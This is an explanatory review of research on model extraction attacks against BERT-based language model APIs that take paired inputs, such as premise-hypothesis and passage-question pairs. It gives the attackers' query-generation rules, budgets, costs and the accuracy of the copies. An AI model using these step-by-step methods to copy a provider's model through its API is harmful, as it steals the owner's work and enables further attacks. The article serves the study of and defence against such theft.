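# Model extraction attacks on models that take paired inputs

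## What model extraction is and what paired inputs change

A model extraction attack copies a machine learning model by sending it inputs, recording its outputs and training a second model on those inputs and outputs. The original is called the victim model, and the attacker can query it but not inspect it. The second model is called the copy, or the extracted, surrogate, substitute or student model. Commercial models are targets because many companies rent out access to them through an application programming interface (API) instead of releasing them. A customer sends text or an image, pays per query and receives a prediction. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019) observe in *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* that this business depends on keeping the model private, and that a competitor able to rebuild the model through the API would threaten the business.

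Many language models take a single text, such as a review, and return a label. Others take two texts and return a result about how they relate, such as whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, where a passage answers a question, or how well a document matches a search query. To copy a model with paired inputs, the attacker has to invent both texts in each pair and make them fit together well enough for the victim model's output to be informative. Most of the controlled evidence on this dates from 2019 to 2021 and concerns BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018. In the central study, *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) attacked three models with paired inputs and one with single inputs.

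### What the attacker sees, pays for and wants

A threat model lists what an attack assumes about the attacker. In Pal and colleagues' version, the attacker can submit any text and knows which labels the victim may return. The victim's parameters, gradients and training data are hidden, and its architecture may be too. Every query has a cost, and a total budget caps the number of queries. Krishna and colleagues work under much the same restrictions but add the important assumption that the attacker can download a large pretrained language model for free, just as the victim's owner did.

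Money is only one reason to keep the number of queries down. *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (2021), another attack on BERT-based services, assumes a limited query budget because heavy traffic might alarm the provider and the attacker might lose the account.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two motives for model extraction, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants a free substitute for a product that someone else paid to develop. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a local copy for preparing further attacks, because they can inspect its parameters and run it without paying for each query. One such attack uses adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model err. In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021), the attacker builds the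 copy, crafts adversarial examples on it, and then uses them against the victim model. In *Killing One Bird with Two Stones*, the attacker uses the copy to infer private attributes instead.

The term has since widened. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Gong and Li, 2025) uses it to include extracting training data and attacking prompts, as well as copying a model's function. The research on paired inputs is about functional copying, the older meaning.

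### The extraction loop

The attack begins with a query generator, a procedure that produces the inputs $x_1$ to $x_m$. It may draw on public text or make up its own. The attacker sends these inputs to the victim $g$ and stores each one with its answer. This gives the attacker a labelled dataset, $\{(x_i, g(x_i))\}$, without hiring annotators.

The attacker then trains a copy $g'$ on this dataset. In the BERT setting, this means fine-tuning: taking a model that has already learned general features of language and continuing its training on a narrow task. The model has two parts. A large encoder turns text into vectors, and a small task-specific layer, often a single one, turns the vectors into an answer. Krishna and colleagues start the encoder from its public parameter values and the task layer from random ones, then train both together with a small learning rate. A common training objective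 is the cross-entropy loss, which Jagielski and colleagues also give for targets that come from another model:

$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k} g(x_i)_k \,\log g'(x_i)_k$$

Here $k$ runs over the possible labels. The loss grows when the copy assigns a low probability to a label that the victim assigned a high probability.

The attacker replaces $g(x_i)$ with a soft or hard label, depending on how much the API reveals. Suppose a victim assigns 0.7 to entailment, 0.2 to neutral and 0.1 to contradiction. A soft label is this whole distribution. A hard label is only the top answer, "entailment", which enters the formula as 1, 0, 0. The soft label gives the attacker more information, such as neutral being twice as likely as contradiction, but Krishna and colleagues lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on each of three classification tasks when they trained on hard labels instead.

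Model extraction resembles distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Krishna and Papernot explain how the two differ in *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?* Someone who distils a model usually has its training data, or similar data, and can see its confidence scores and sometimes its internal vectors. An extraction attacker often has neither the data nor this access to the model. Distillation also aims to produce a smaller model, while extraction aims to produce an accurate one of any size.

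Some attackers repeat the cycle of querying and training. Pal and colleagues query a random sample first, train a rough copy, run that copy over a large pool of public text and use its predictions to choose the next batch of queries. This is active learning, which means choosing the most useful examples to label when only a limited number can be labelled. Krishna and colleagues write all their queries in advance, so Krishna and Papernot describe the results as a lower bound on what a more sophisticated attacker could do.

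### How a BERT-type model takes in a pair

BERT has one input channel, so a pair of texts has to become a single sequence. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) put a special classification token first, followed by the first text, a separator token and the second text. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) Each token enters the network as the sum of three vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position and one for which text it belongs to. In every layer, each token can draw on every other token in either text. Earlier systems for text pairs commonly encoded the two texts separately and compared them afterwards, whereas BERT compares them throughout the network. It treats a single text as a pair whose second text is empty.

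BERT's pretraining includes practice with pairs. Devlin and colleagues trained it to classify whether the second sentence in a pair truly followed the first, as it did in half of the pairs, or was chosen at random. Removing this task lowered scores on inference and question answering, though in most cases by about half a point. An attacker who downloads the public encoder also gets this benefit.

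The output depends on the task layer:

- Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The layer takes the final vector $C$ of the classification token, multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$ with one row per class, and converts the three resulting scores into probabilities with the softmax function. In BERT-large, where $C$ has 1,024 entries, $W$ holds 3,072 numbers, against roughly 340 million parameters in the encoder.
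- Extractive question answering has no fixed list of labels. The answer is a span, a stretch of text in the passage. The layer consists of a start vector $S$ and an end vector $E$. If $T_i$ is the final vector of token $i$, the span from $i$ to $j$ has the score $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$, and the model returns the highest-scoring span that does not end before it begins.
- Yes/no question answering is again classification, this time of a passage and a question into two classes.

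### The tasks and their datasets

The victim models in the main experiments learned their tasks from public research datasets. The NLI dataset is MNLI, introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) and built from ten genres of English. Annotators wrote three hypotheses for each premise: one that must be true, one that must be false and one that could be either. A typical contradiction pairs the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way" with the hypothesis "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later."

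SQuAD (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains more than 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, each with a span of the paragraph as its answer. Extraction papers use version 1.1. BoolQ (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) contains 16,000 yes/no questions that people had typed into Google's search engine, each with a Wikipedia passage in which an annotator had found the answer. SST-2, the single-input comparison, is a set of sentences with positive or negative sentiment.

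The size of the victim's training set also serves as the unit for the query budget, the number of queries that the attacker sends. A budget of 1x equals that size and 10x is ten times as many. Krishna and colleagues priced the 1x budgets from Google's rates of the time:

| Dataset | Input | Victim's output | Queries at 1x | Estimated cost in US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | one sentence | positive or negative | 67,349 | 62.35 |
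| MNLI | premise and hypothesis | entailment, neutral or contradiction | 392,702 | 387.82 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | passage and question | a span of the passage | 87,599 | 115.01 |
| BoolQ | passage and question | yes or no | 9,427 | 5.42 |

That is about a tenth of a cent per query. The figures for the three paired tasks are extrapolations, because Google sold sentiment analysis but no NLI or question answering service. An attacker with several accounts could also have paid less by using free allowances. The order of magnitude is still hard to dispute. Even the most expensive attack in the study, at 50x on BoolQ, cost an estimated $516.

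### How to score a copy

Accuracy is the share of real test inputs on which the copy gives the correct answer. Agreement, also called fidelity, is the share on which it gives the victim's answer, right or wrong. For a victim $f$, a copy $\tilde{f}$ and a test set $D$, Pal and colleagues write:

$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = \tilde{f}(x)]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise, whether or not they are correct. Suppose the victim and the copy each make ten mistakes on 100 yes/no questions, so both have 90% accuracy. Their agreement is 100% if they fail on the same ten questions and 80% if they fail on entirely different ones. Either copy could be good enough for a thief, but the first is better for reconnaissance because, as Jagielski and colleagues note, more adversarial examples carry over to the victim from a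 faithful copy.

Jagielski and colleagues also define a stricter goal, functional equivalence, under which the two models give the same output for every possible input. In many networks, an attacker cannot recover the exact weights. In a common type of network, for instance, doubling the weights that lead into a neuron and halving those that lead out of it changes no output, so an attacker could not tell from any set of queries which version the victim uses.

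Answer spans need a more forgiving measure, because two spans can differ by a word and mean the same thing. Rajpurkar and colleagues use two scores, both of which ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) gives credit only for identical text. F1 measures word overlap through precision, the share of the predicted words that occur in the reference answer, and recall, the share of the reference words that occur in the prediction:

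$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the reference is "monsoon trough" and the prediction is "movement of the monsoon trough", the prediction has four words after the article is removed. Two of them occur in the reference, so precision is 0.5. Both reference words occur in the prediction, so recall is 1. F1 is then 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67, while EM is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts, and the final score is the average over all questions. Human answers often differ in this way too, scoring 86.8 F1 but only 77.0 EM on the original SQuAD test set. Agreement on spans is measured with the victim's answer as the reference.

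### Why two unrelated halves teach the copy little

In all three paired datasets, annotators wrote or chose one half of each pair based on the other. MNLI's annotators wrote each hypothesis in response to its premise, SQuAD's wrote their questions with the paragraph on the screen, and BoolQ's searched an article for a passage that answered the question. An attacker who draws the two halves independently gets pairs unlike those the victim model was trained on.

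When Krishna and colleagues sampled NLI premises and hypotheses independently, the victim model almost always returned neutral or contradiction. A copy trained on these answers gets very few examples of entailment. MNLI's three classes are about equally common, so a copy that never predicts entailment can be right on at most about two thirds of the test pairs, however large the query budget.

The loss can also be measured in bits. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) formulates the attacker's problem as choosing, within the budget, the queries that yield the most information about the victim. A hard label with three possible values carries at most 1.58 bits, and only if all three are equally common. If the victim returned neutral 90% of the time and contradiction 10% of the time, each label would carry about 0.47 bits on average.

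Question answering fails differently, because a model for SQuAD 1.1 cannot return "no answer". Given a question unrelated to the passage, it still returns the highest-scoring span, which need not reflect any match between the two. BoolQ models likewise have to output yes or no. Clark and colleagues found that models given only the question did very poorly on BoolQ, so a copy needs to learn how the question and passage relate.

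Sentiment classifiers are easier to extract because they take a single input, so the attacker doesn't need a second input that fits the first, and even a meaningless string may contain words that lean positive or negative. Most earlier extraction research attacked image classifiers, often by searching for inputs close to the boundary between two classes. Krishna and colleagues consider this method unsuited to text because words, unlike pixel values, do not vary continuously. The only earlier extraction of text models they identify is by Pal and colleagues, who used natural Wikipedia sentences to copy small networks for single-input tasks. Krishna and colleagues present their use of paired inputs as one way their study goes further.

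Krishna and colleagues began with two general-purpose generators. RANDOM strings together randomly drawn words, and WIKI starts from Wikipedia text. Neither was enough on its own for tasks in which the two halves of the input interact, so they added task-specific rules that build the second half from words in the first.

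## Building premise and hypothesis pairs

For NLI, the attacker produces a premise, copies it and changes up to three words of the copy to get the hypothesis. Krishna and colleagues adopted this rule because premises and hypotheses in real data often share many words. Their victim was a BERT-large model trained on MNLI, and they took text from WikiText-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles.

### The two generators

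RANDOM and WIKI differ only in how the attacker produces the premise. Both start from a list of the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103.

1. Produce a premise. In RANDOM, the attacker takes the length of a random WikiText-103 sentence and draws that many words from the list, with every word equally likely. In WIKI, the attacker takes a random sentence from the corpus and replaces each word that is not on the list with a random word that is.
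2. Copy the premise, pick one of its words at random and put a random word from the list in its place. Repeat the replacement twice more. The result is the hypothesis.
3. Send the pair to the victim and record the probabilities for the three labels.

Krishna and Papernot's later summary describes RANDOM as drawing words in proportion to their frequency, but the original study did this only for question answering. For NLI, it found that drawing words uniformly was more effective.

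One WIKI premise is "voyage have used a variety of methods to Industrial their Trade". The stray capitals and broken grammar suggest that "voyage", "Industrial" and "Trade" replaced rarer words in the original sentence. Changing three of the premise's eleven words then gave the hypothesis "descent have used a officially of methods exhibition Industrial their Trade". The victim returned entailment for this pair with a probability of 99.90%.

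The attacker stores the pair with the victim's answer, even though no reader would say that the second string follows from the first. The answer doesn't have to be sensible, because the copy only has to learn how the victim responds. A RANDOM pair looks even stranger. The premise "Mike zone fights Woods Second State known, defined come" became the hypothesis "Mike zone released, Woods Second HMS males defined come", and the victim returned contradiction with a probability of 99.89%.

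Some pairs differ in fewer than three words because the second or third replacement can fall on a position that has already changed. With an eight-word premise, this should happen about a third of the time. In one published RANDOM example, the eight-word halves differ in only two places, where one has "displacement" and "copper" and the other has "José" and "officer". The victim model labeled that pair neutral.

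*The Thieves on Sesame Street are Polyglots* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2020) reused the three-word rule but generated the hypothesis first and derived the premise from it. The order makes no difference with random words, because replacing some of them with others from the same list gives the same kind of pair in either direction. It could matter with Wikipedia text, because WIKI's premise is closer to real English than its hypothesis.

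### How much the two halves should share

The best evidence on pair construction comes from an ablation, an experiment that varies one ingredient of a method at a time. Krishna and colleagues trained copies on pairs from several generators and measured each copy's accuracy on MNLI's development set, which consists of real pairs not used in training.

| How the attacker makes the hypothesis | Accuracy with random-word premises | Accuracy with Wikipedia premises |
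|---|---|---|
| Independently of the premise | 54.6% | 52.0% |
| By shuffling the premise | 66.6% | 56.1% |
| By replacing one word | 76.7% | 72.8% |
| By replacing two words | 77.0% | 74.6% |
| By replacing three words | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| By replacing four words | 77.7% | 76.5% |

The copy learns something even when the premise and hypothesis are chosen independently, since guessing among three labels would give about 33% accuracy. Making the hypothesis by replacing one word of the premise instead adds 22 points with random words and 21 with Wikipedia sentences. The number of replaced words matters far less. Between one and four replacements, accuracy varies by less than two points with random words and less than four with Wikipedia sentences.

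There is little reason to treat three as the best number. With Wikipedia premises, accuracy was still rising at four, the highest number tested. With random words, it fell by 0.4 points between three and four, but the figures include no measure of variation between training runs, so a difference that small may be noise.

The table's random words came from MNLI's own vocabulary, which an outside attacker would not have, so their apparent advantage over real sentences is misleading. When the premise words came from the full WikiText-103 vocabulary instead, three replacements gave 74.6%, below the 76.0% for Wikipedia sentences. Restricting the words to the 10,000 most frequent, as the final RANDOM and WIKI generators do, raised accuracy to 76.3% for random words and 77.8% for Wikipedia sentences. On roughly comparable vocabularies, then, real sentences add about 1.5 points and frequent words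 slightly more. A badly chosen vocabulary can lower accuracy much further. When Keskar and colleagues used words from papers on COVID-19, their copy's accuracy fell to chance.

It is unclear where RANDOM's replacement words come from. Krishna and colleagues say in their description of the generator that they come from the 10,000 frequent WikiText-103 words, but their ablation table lists MNLI's vocabulary as the source. If the table is correct, the RANDOM attack used a little knowledge of the victim's training data, contrary to their claim that neither generator did.

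### Why a few changed words work

Krishna and colleagues attribute the pattern to the balance of labels the victim returns. The victim almost never returns entailment when the premise and hypothesis are generated independently, but it usually does when the hypothesis is a shuffled copy of the premise. When the two differ by three or four words, all three labels appear often enough for the copy to learn each one.

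The independent pairs fit this account well. The copies trained on them scored 52.0% and 54.6%, below the maximum of about two thirds for a copy that never predicts entailment. Shuffling instead produces few examples of neutral and contradiction. Copies trained on the two shuffled sets still scored 56.1% and 66.6%, while a copy that always predicted entailment would score only about a third. The victim's answers must therefore have contained some information about the other two labels, perhaps in the smaller probabilities.

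McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found that NLI models rely on a shortcut, which they call the lexical overlap heuristic, of predicting entailment if every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. This can lead a model to treat a scrambled sentence as following from the original. The shortcut correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". It also predicts entailment, wrongly, if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words in a different order.

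MNLI encourages this shortcut. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it, so a model that follows it is right on 89% of the pairs where it applies. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could learn to treat negation as a special case and otherwise keep using the shortcut.

McCoy and colleagues built a dataset called HANS to test for the heuristic directly. It contains 30,000 template-generated pairs for this heuristic and two narrower versions of it. The heuristics give the right answer for only half of the pairs. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT-base, were nearly always right on that half but mostly scored below 10% on the other, where guessing would give 50%. BERT did better than the other models on some kinds of pair, reaching 39% when the premise joined two nouns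 with "and". It scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

A shuffled premise is an extreme case of the same word overlap, so one would expect a BERT model to answer entailment. The tests on HANS used grammatical sentences and a smaller BERT than the extraction study, but the two findings agree. They also suggest why replacing one word helps so much. When nearly all the words match, the victim's answer probably depends on the few that differ, and a random replacement can push it towards any of the three labels.

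The label-balance explanation is plausible but not fully established. Krishna and colleagues state it without publishing how often the victim returned each label. Replacing a few words also makes the pairs more like real MNLI pairs, which tend to share words, as well as balancing the labels. An experiment could separate these two effects by generating a very large number of independent pairs, discarding those the victim labelled neutral or contradiction until the labels were balanced, and training a copy on the rest. If that copy still did badly, balance could not be the whole explanation. The comparison with shuffling has a similar weakness, because shuffling keeps every word but also changes the word order. Using an unaltered copy of the premise as the hypothesis would have shown the effect of complete overlap alone, but the ablation does not include this test.

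Because the three-word rule never moves a word, its pairs contain no direct evidence about how the victim handles changes in word order. If a copy handled them differently, this would barely affect the accuracy figures, since only about 0.6% of MNLI's training pairs have a hypothesis made entirely of words from the premise.

### Accuracy and query budget

At a budget of 1x, the RANDOM copy, trained on random words, reached 76.3%, and the WIKI copy, trained on Wikipedia text, reached 77.8%. These are 9.5 and 8.0 points below the victim's 85.8%. Krishna and colleagues then varied the budget and, for comparison, trained BERT-large on the same amounts of real MNLI data with human labels.

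| Number of training pairs | Real pairs | RANDOM copy | WIKI copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1x | 81.9% | 59.1% | 68.0% |
| 0.2x | 83.1% | 70.6% | 71.6% |
| 0.5x | 85.1% | 75.7% | 75.9% |
| 1x | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| 2x | – | 77.5% | 78.9% |
| 5x | – | 78.5% | 79.7% |
| 10x | – | 77.6% | 79.3% |

Most of the gain from extra queries comes by 1x. Going from 0.1x to 1x adds 9.8 points for WIKI, while going from 1x to 10x adds 1.5 and would raise the estimated cost to almost $3,900. Both generators did best at 5x. Pair construction also matters, since the WIKI copy at 0.1x scored 68.0% with about 39,000 queries, well above the 52.0% from independently chosen Wikipedia sentences in the ablation.

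More queries do not make up for the artificial pairs. A model trained on a tenth of the real data scored 81.9%, higher than any WIKI copy, including the one trained on almost four million queries. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, where the victim labeled the real pairs too. Their BERT-base victim had an accuracy of 83.64%. A copy made by querying it with a random 10% of its training pairs reached 77.85%, and one made with half of the pairs reached 81.94%. When Krishna and colleagues attacked a BERT-base victim with WIKI pairs at the 1x budget, their copies reached 75.7% with BERT-base and 76.3% with BERT-large.

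Shafran and colleagues argue that the threat from extraction is often exaggerated, because an attacker who needs real data has costs comparable to those of the victim's owner. In their experiments, copies trained on real inputs did about equally well whether the labels were the victim's probabilities, its top answers or the true labels from the dataset. The attacker was therefore using the victim to label data, which may not be the cheapest way to get labels.

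This is a strong objection for English NLI, since anyone who wants such a model can download MNLI and train on it. The objection is weaker when a company has trained its model on private pairs, which an outsider cannot download. The artificial pairs may then be the only ones available to an attacker, who would have to accept a copy that is eight to ten points worse or go without one.

Combining real and artificial pairs also works well. Keskar and colleagues trained a copy first on artificial pairs, then on a small sample of MNLI with the true labels. On the English part of XNLI, a collection of NLI test pairs in 15 languages, the copy's accuracy was 77.0% without real data, 82.9% with 1% of MNLI (about 3,900 pairs), and 86.2% with 5%. Mixing the same real pairs into the artificial ones from the start helped slightly less, giving 82.1% and 84.9%. A few thousand real examples improved this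 copy more than millions of extra artificial queries improved the WIKI copy, although the two studies used different models and test sets.

The attacker's choice of encoder matters about as much as these details of the generator. Against the same BERT-large victim, a BERT-large copy trained on WIKI pairs reached 77.8% accuracy, but a copy using the smaller BERT-base reached only 72.5%. Keskar and colleagues attacked RoBERTa-Large, a later and stronger relative of BERT. Using only random-word pairs and hard labels, they trained a RoBERTa-Large copy with 84.3% accuracy, compared with the victim's 90.6%. That loss of 6.3 points is smaller than the 9.5 points lost in the RANDOM attack on BERT-large, so a better encoder can bring the copy closer to its victim's accuracy with much the same kind of pair.

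Keskar's team was mainly interested in using a multilingual encoder to produce copies that also work in languages other than English. If the attacker starts from such an encoder, artificial English pairs are enough to train the copy. The copy that scored 77.0% on English XNLI scored 71.8% on Spanish and 60.3% on Urdu, although the victim was an English model and the attacker had no NLI examples in either language.

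### Comparison with a single-input task

Models for SST-2, the sentiment task, are much easier to copy than those for MNLI. Krishna and colleagues' victim model had an accuracy of 93.1% on SST-2, the RANDOM copy 90.1% and the WIKI copy 91.4%. The copies lost 3.0 and 1.7 points, compared with 9.5 and 8.0 on MNLI.

Pairing may not explain the whole difference, because SST-2 and MNLI differ in other ways too. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on SST-2, which has two labels, and 33% on MNLI, which has three. This accounts for little of the gap, since the RANDOM copy keeps 93% of the victim's advantage over guessing on SST-2 and 82% on MNLI. Other differences are harder to correct for. For instance, inference can depend on quantity or world knowledge as well as on individual words. The victim is also less accurate on MNLI, which suggests that the task is harder even for a model trained on real data.

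Comparing artificial with real data within each task removes some of this difficulty. At 0.1x, WIKI queries gave 89.6% on SST-2, almost as good as the 90.4% from the same amount of real data. On MNLI the figures were 68.0% and 81.9%, even though 0.1x there means almost six times as many queries. Artificial queries are therefore a much closer substitute for real data in sentiment classification than in NLI. Pairing may well be the reason, but two tasks are too few to prove it. The ablation is better evidence because it changes only the relation between the halves of each pair, while the task and the victim stay the same.

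### Research since 2025

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report the accuracy of a newly extracted sentence-pair classifier, so the figures from 2019 to 2023 remain the best available. Researchers have largely moved on to other targets. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) traces attacks on text models from small recurrent networks through BERT to large language models. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark from October, uses 100,000 queries, 80% of which are general user instructions from real chats. The rest come from eleven datasets on subjects such as mathematics, science and common sense, and are mostly questions.

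The older pairs are still used to test defences. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested whether a provider could tell hostile traffic from normal traffic. The hostile traffic was queries generated from WikiText-103 in the style of the BERT attacks, and the normal traffic included genuine MNLI inputs. The copies they trained to see what an attacker would lose by evading the detector were for SST-2.

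## Building passage and question pairs

For question answering, the attacker draws random words from a passage and formats them as a question. Unlike the NLI rule, which keeps most of the premise in place, this rule discards the word order and with it the grammar. Krishna and colleagues used it against two BERT-large models, one trained on SQuAD 1.1 and the other on BoolQ. The attack came close to the SQuAD model's accuracy but was much less successful against the BoolQ model.

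### From passage to question

RANDOM and WIKI again differ only in the first half of the pair.

1. Produce a passage. In WIKI, the attacker takes a random paragraph from WikiText-103 and leaves it unaltered. In RANDOM, the attacker takes the length of a random WikiText-103 paragraph and draws that many words from the corpus's full vocabulary, so that a word's chance of selection matches its frequency in the corpus.
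2. Pick a whole number from 5 to 15 and draw that many words from the passage, with every word equally likely.
3. Put a starter word in front, chosen at random from a list of 22, and a question mark at the end.
4. Send the pair to the victim and record the span it returns.

Only nine of the 22 starters are question words such as "What", "Who" and "Why". The others include "According", "During" and "In", which can also open questions, as in "In what year did the war end?"

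The generator turned a WIKI passage about the album *Dookie* into the question "What are lists feature prominent 'adapted Acclaimed are various information media.?", and the victim answered "must have". In the passage, this answer appears between "various" and "lists", which are both in the question. One RANDOM question reads "How workforce. Stop who new of Jordan et Wood, displayed the?" The victim answered "Alumni terrestrial the of of roads Kashyap", which comes directly after "Stop" in the passage. Both answers are next to a word that the question repeats, although two published examples are too few to establish a pattern.

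For BoolQ, Krishna and colleagues used the same procedure but left out the question mark, because BoolQ's questions have none, and started the questions instead with "the" or one of ten verbs such as "is", "did" and "can". All ten verbs are among the opening words that Clark and colleagues used to collect the dataset's questions. Anyone could guess that yes/no questions begin with such verbs, but the missing question mark is harder to guess, so the attack relied on a little knowledge of the victim's training format.

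### What each ingredient adds

Krishna and colleagues trained copies on several versions of the SQuAD pairs, with and without the starter word and question mark. The table gives each copy's F1 on real SQuAD questions.

| How the attacker makes the passage | Question is passage words only | With starter word and question mark | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 81.7 | 86.1 (WIKI) | 4.4 |
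| Words drawn by frequency, WikiText-103 paragraph lengths | 71.0 | 79.1 (RANDOM) | 8.1 |
| Words drawn by frequency, SQuAD paragraph lengths | 70.7 | 80.7 | 10.0 |
| Words drawn uniformly, SQuAD paragraph lengths | 52.8 | 72.6 | 19.8 |

The starter and the question mark take the attacker no effort to add and help in every row, most where the passage is least like English. The ablation always adds or removes them together, so it cannot separate their effects.

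The starter is the better candidate because the first word of a question often indicates the type of answer. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) calls this shortcut type matching. If a question asks for a person and the passage names only one, a model can return that name without reading further. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) tested a crude rule that looked only at the first word. For example, it returned the first person named in the passage for "who" and the first date for "when". On four of five datasets, the rule achieved more than 40% of a BERT model's F1. If the victim has learned such associations, a nonsensical question beginning with "When" may still make it return a date, and the copy can learn the association from that answer.

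Some of the gain may also come from making the training questions more like the test questions. When a copy is trained on bare strings of words, questions that start with a word like "What" and end with a question mark first appear in the test.

The choice of words for the passage matters about as much. At SQuAD lengths, drawing words by frequency instead of uniformly adds 8.1 points if the question has the starter and question mark, and 17.9 if it has neither. Uniform drawing worked better for NLI, but there the words came from the 10,000 most frequent. Here uniform drawing uses the whole WikiText-103 vocabulary, so the passage consists largely of rare words and rarely contains "the" or "of". The length of the passage makes little difference, at most 1.6 points.

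The attacker also loses little by not having the victim's own passages. When Krishna and colleagues applied the full question rule to SQuAD's real paragraphs, the copy's exact match score was 78.1, compared with 77.1 for WIKI. Real questions with human answers on the same paragraphs gave 83.9, which suggests that most of WIKI's remaining deficit comes from the questions and their answers. SQuAD's paragraphs also come from Wikipedia, so the comparison doesn't show whether passages matter more for a victim trained on, say, medical records.

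### Why the question takes its words from the passage

A SQuAD model has to find a place in the passage, and the words that the passage shares with the question are a good guide to it. Take the question "Where is Royal and Western Infirmaries located?" The passage mentions "the Royal and Western Infirmaries in Glasgow, Scotland", so the answer is right beside the repeated words. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2021), in *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?*, use this example to introduce a measure of overlap, the share of the question's words that also occur in the passage:

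$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|Q \cap C|}{|Q|}$$

Here $Q$ is the set of words in the question and $C$ is the set of words in the passage. The example scores 0.62. Another question about the same passage scores 0.29. It asks in what arena, "aside from recreational use", people have found a use for iPods. A BERT-base model wrongly answered "entertainment", while the passage supports business.

Shinoda and colleagues split SQuAD 1.1 questions at an overlap of 0.3. BERT-large scored 93.2 F1 above that threshold and 87.7 below it on one held-out set, and 89.9 and 87.8 on another. Overlap therefore helps, but a good model still answers most low-overlap questions. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) reports that larger models rely less on shared words.

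Other experiments suggest that SQuAD models need little beyond these local cues. Sen and Saffari shuffled the sentences of each passage in SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset, and a BERT-base model's F1 fell only from 75.6 to 70.5. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), which predates BERT, researchers deleted words from questions as long as the model's answer stayed the same, often leaving only one or two words. People scored 31.7 F1 on the shortened SQuAD questions, compared with 80.6 on the full ones.

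An attacker has reason to take the question's words from the passage, because the victim can then match them and its answer carries information about how it does so. If the words came from elsewhere, few of them would occur in the passage, apart from common words such as "the", and the copy would have little chance to learn how a question directs the search.

The generated questions share more words with the passage than real questions do. According to *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025), 53% of the words in an average SQuAD question also occur in the passage. In the artificial questions, the share is at least 83%, since everything except the starter comes from the passage. The artificial questions are about as long as real ones, averaging 11 words against 10. But their borrowed words come from all over the passage in no particular order, whereas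 those in a question like the one about the infirmaries appear together in the passage, next to the answer.

Krishna and colleagues give no figure for SQuAD questions whose words come from outside the passage, the counterpart of the independent hypotheses in the NLI ablation, which leaves a gap in the argument. Matching alone also doesn't easily explain the result for uniform drawing. A rare word usually occurs once in a passage and so marks a single spot, while "the" may occur ten times, so uniformly drawn passages should give the clearest matches. They produced the weakest copies, so how closely the passage resembles English must matter too.

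### Accuracy, budget and cost

The SQuAD victim scored 90.6 F1 and 83.9 exact match. At 1x, the WIKI copy scored 86.1 F1 and 77.1 exact match, and the RANDOM copy scored 79.1 and 68.5. The WIKI copy therefore reached 95% of the victim's F1, although none of its training questions made sense.

The gap between the two generators is 7.0 points on SQuAD, compared with 1.5 on MNLI, probably because WIKI leaves the passage unchanged for SQuAD. One half of every SQuAD pair is therefore as natural as the test data, while neither half of WIKI's NLI pairs is real text.

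Krishna and colleagues varied the query budget as they had for MNLI, again with real pairs for comparison.

| Number of training pairs | SQuAD, real pairs (F1) | SQuAD, RANDOM copy (F1) | SQuAD, WIKI copy (F1) | BoolQ, real pairs (accuracy) | BoolQ, WIKI copy (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1x | 84.1 | 60.6 | 72.4 | 63.3% | 62.1% |
| 0.2x | 86.6 | 68.5 | 79.6 | 64.6% | 63.1% |
| 0.5x | 89.0 | 75.8 | 83.8 | 69.9% | 64.7% |
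| 1x | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 76.1% | 66.8% |
| 2x | – | 81.9 | 87.4 | – | 67.6% |
| 5x | – | 84.8 | 88.4 | – | 69.8% |
| 10x | – | 85.8 | 89.4 | – | 70.3% |

On MNLI, both copies peaked at 5x. On SQuAD, both were still improving at 10x, where WIKI was 1.2 points below the victim and slightly ahead of a model trained on half of the real data. Extra queries are a poor substitute for real passages, which Wikipedia provides for free. RANDOM at 10x, with about 876,000 queries, still scored below WIKI at 1x.

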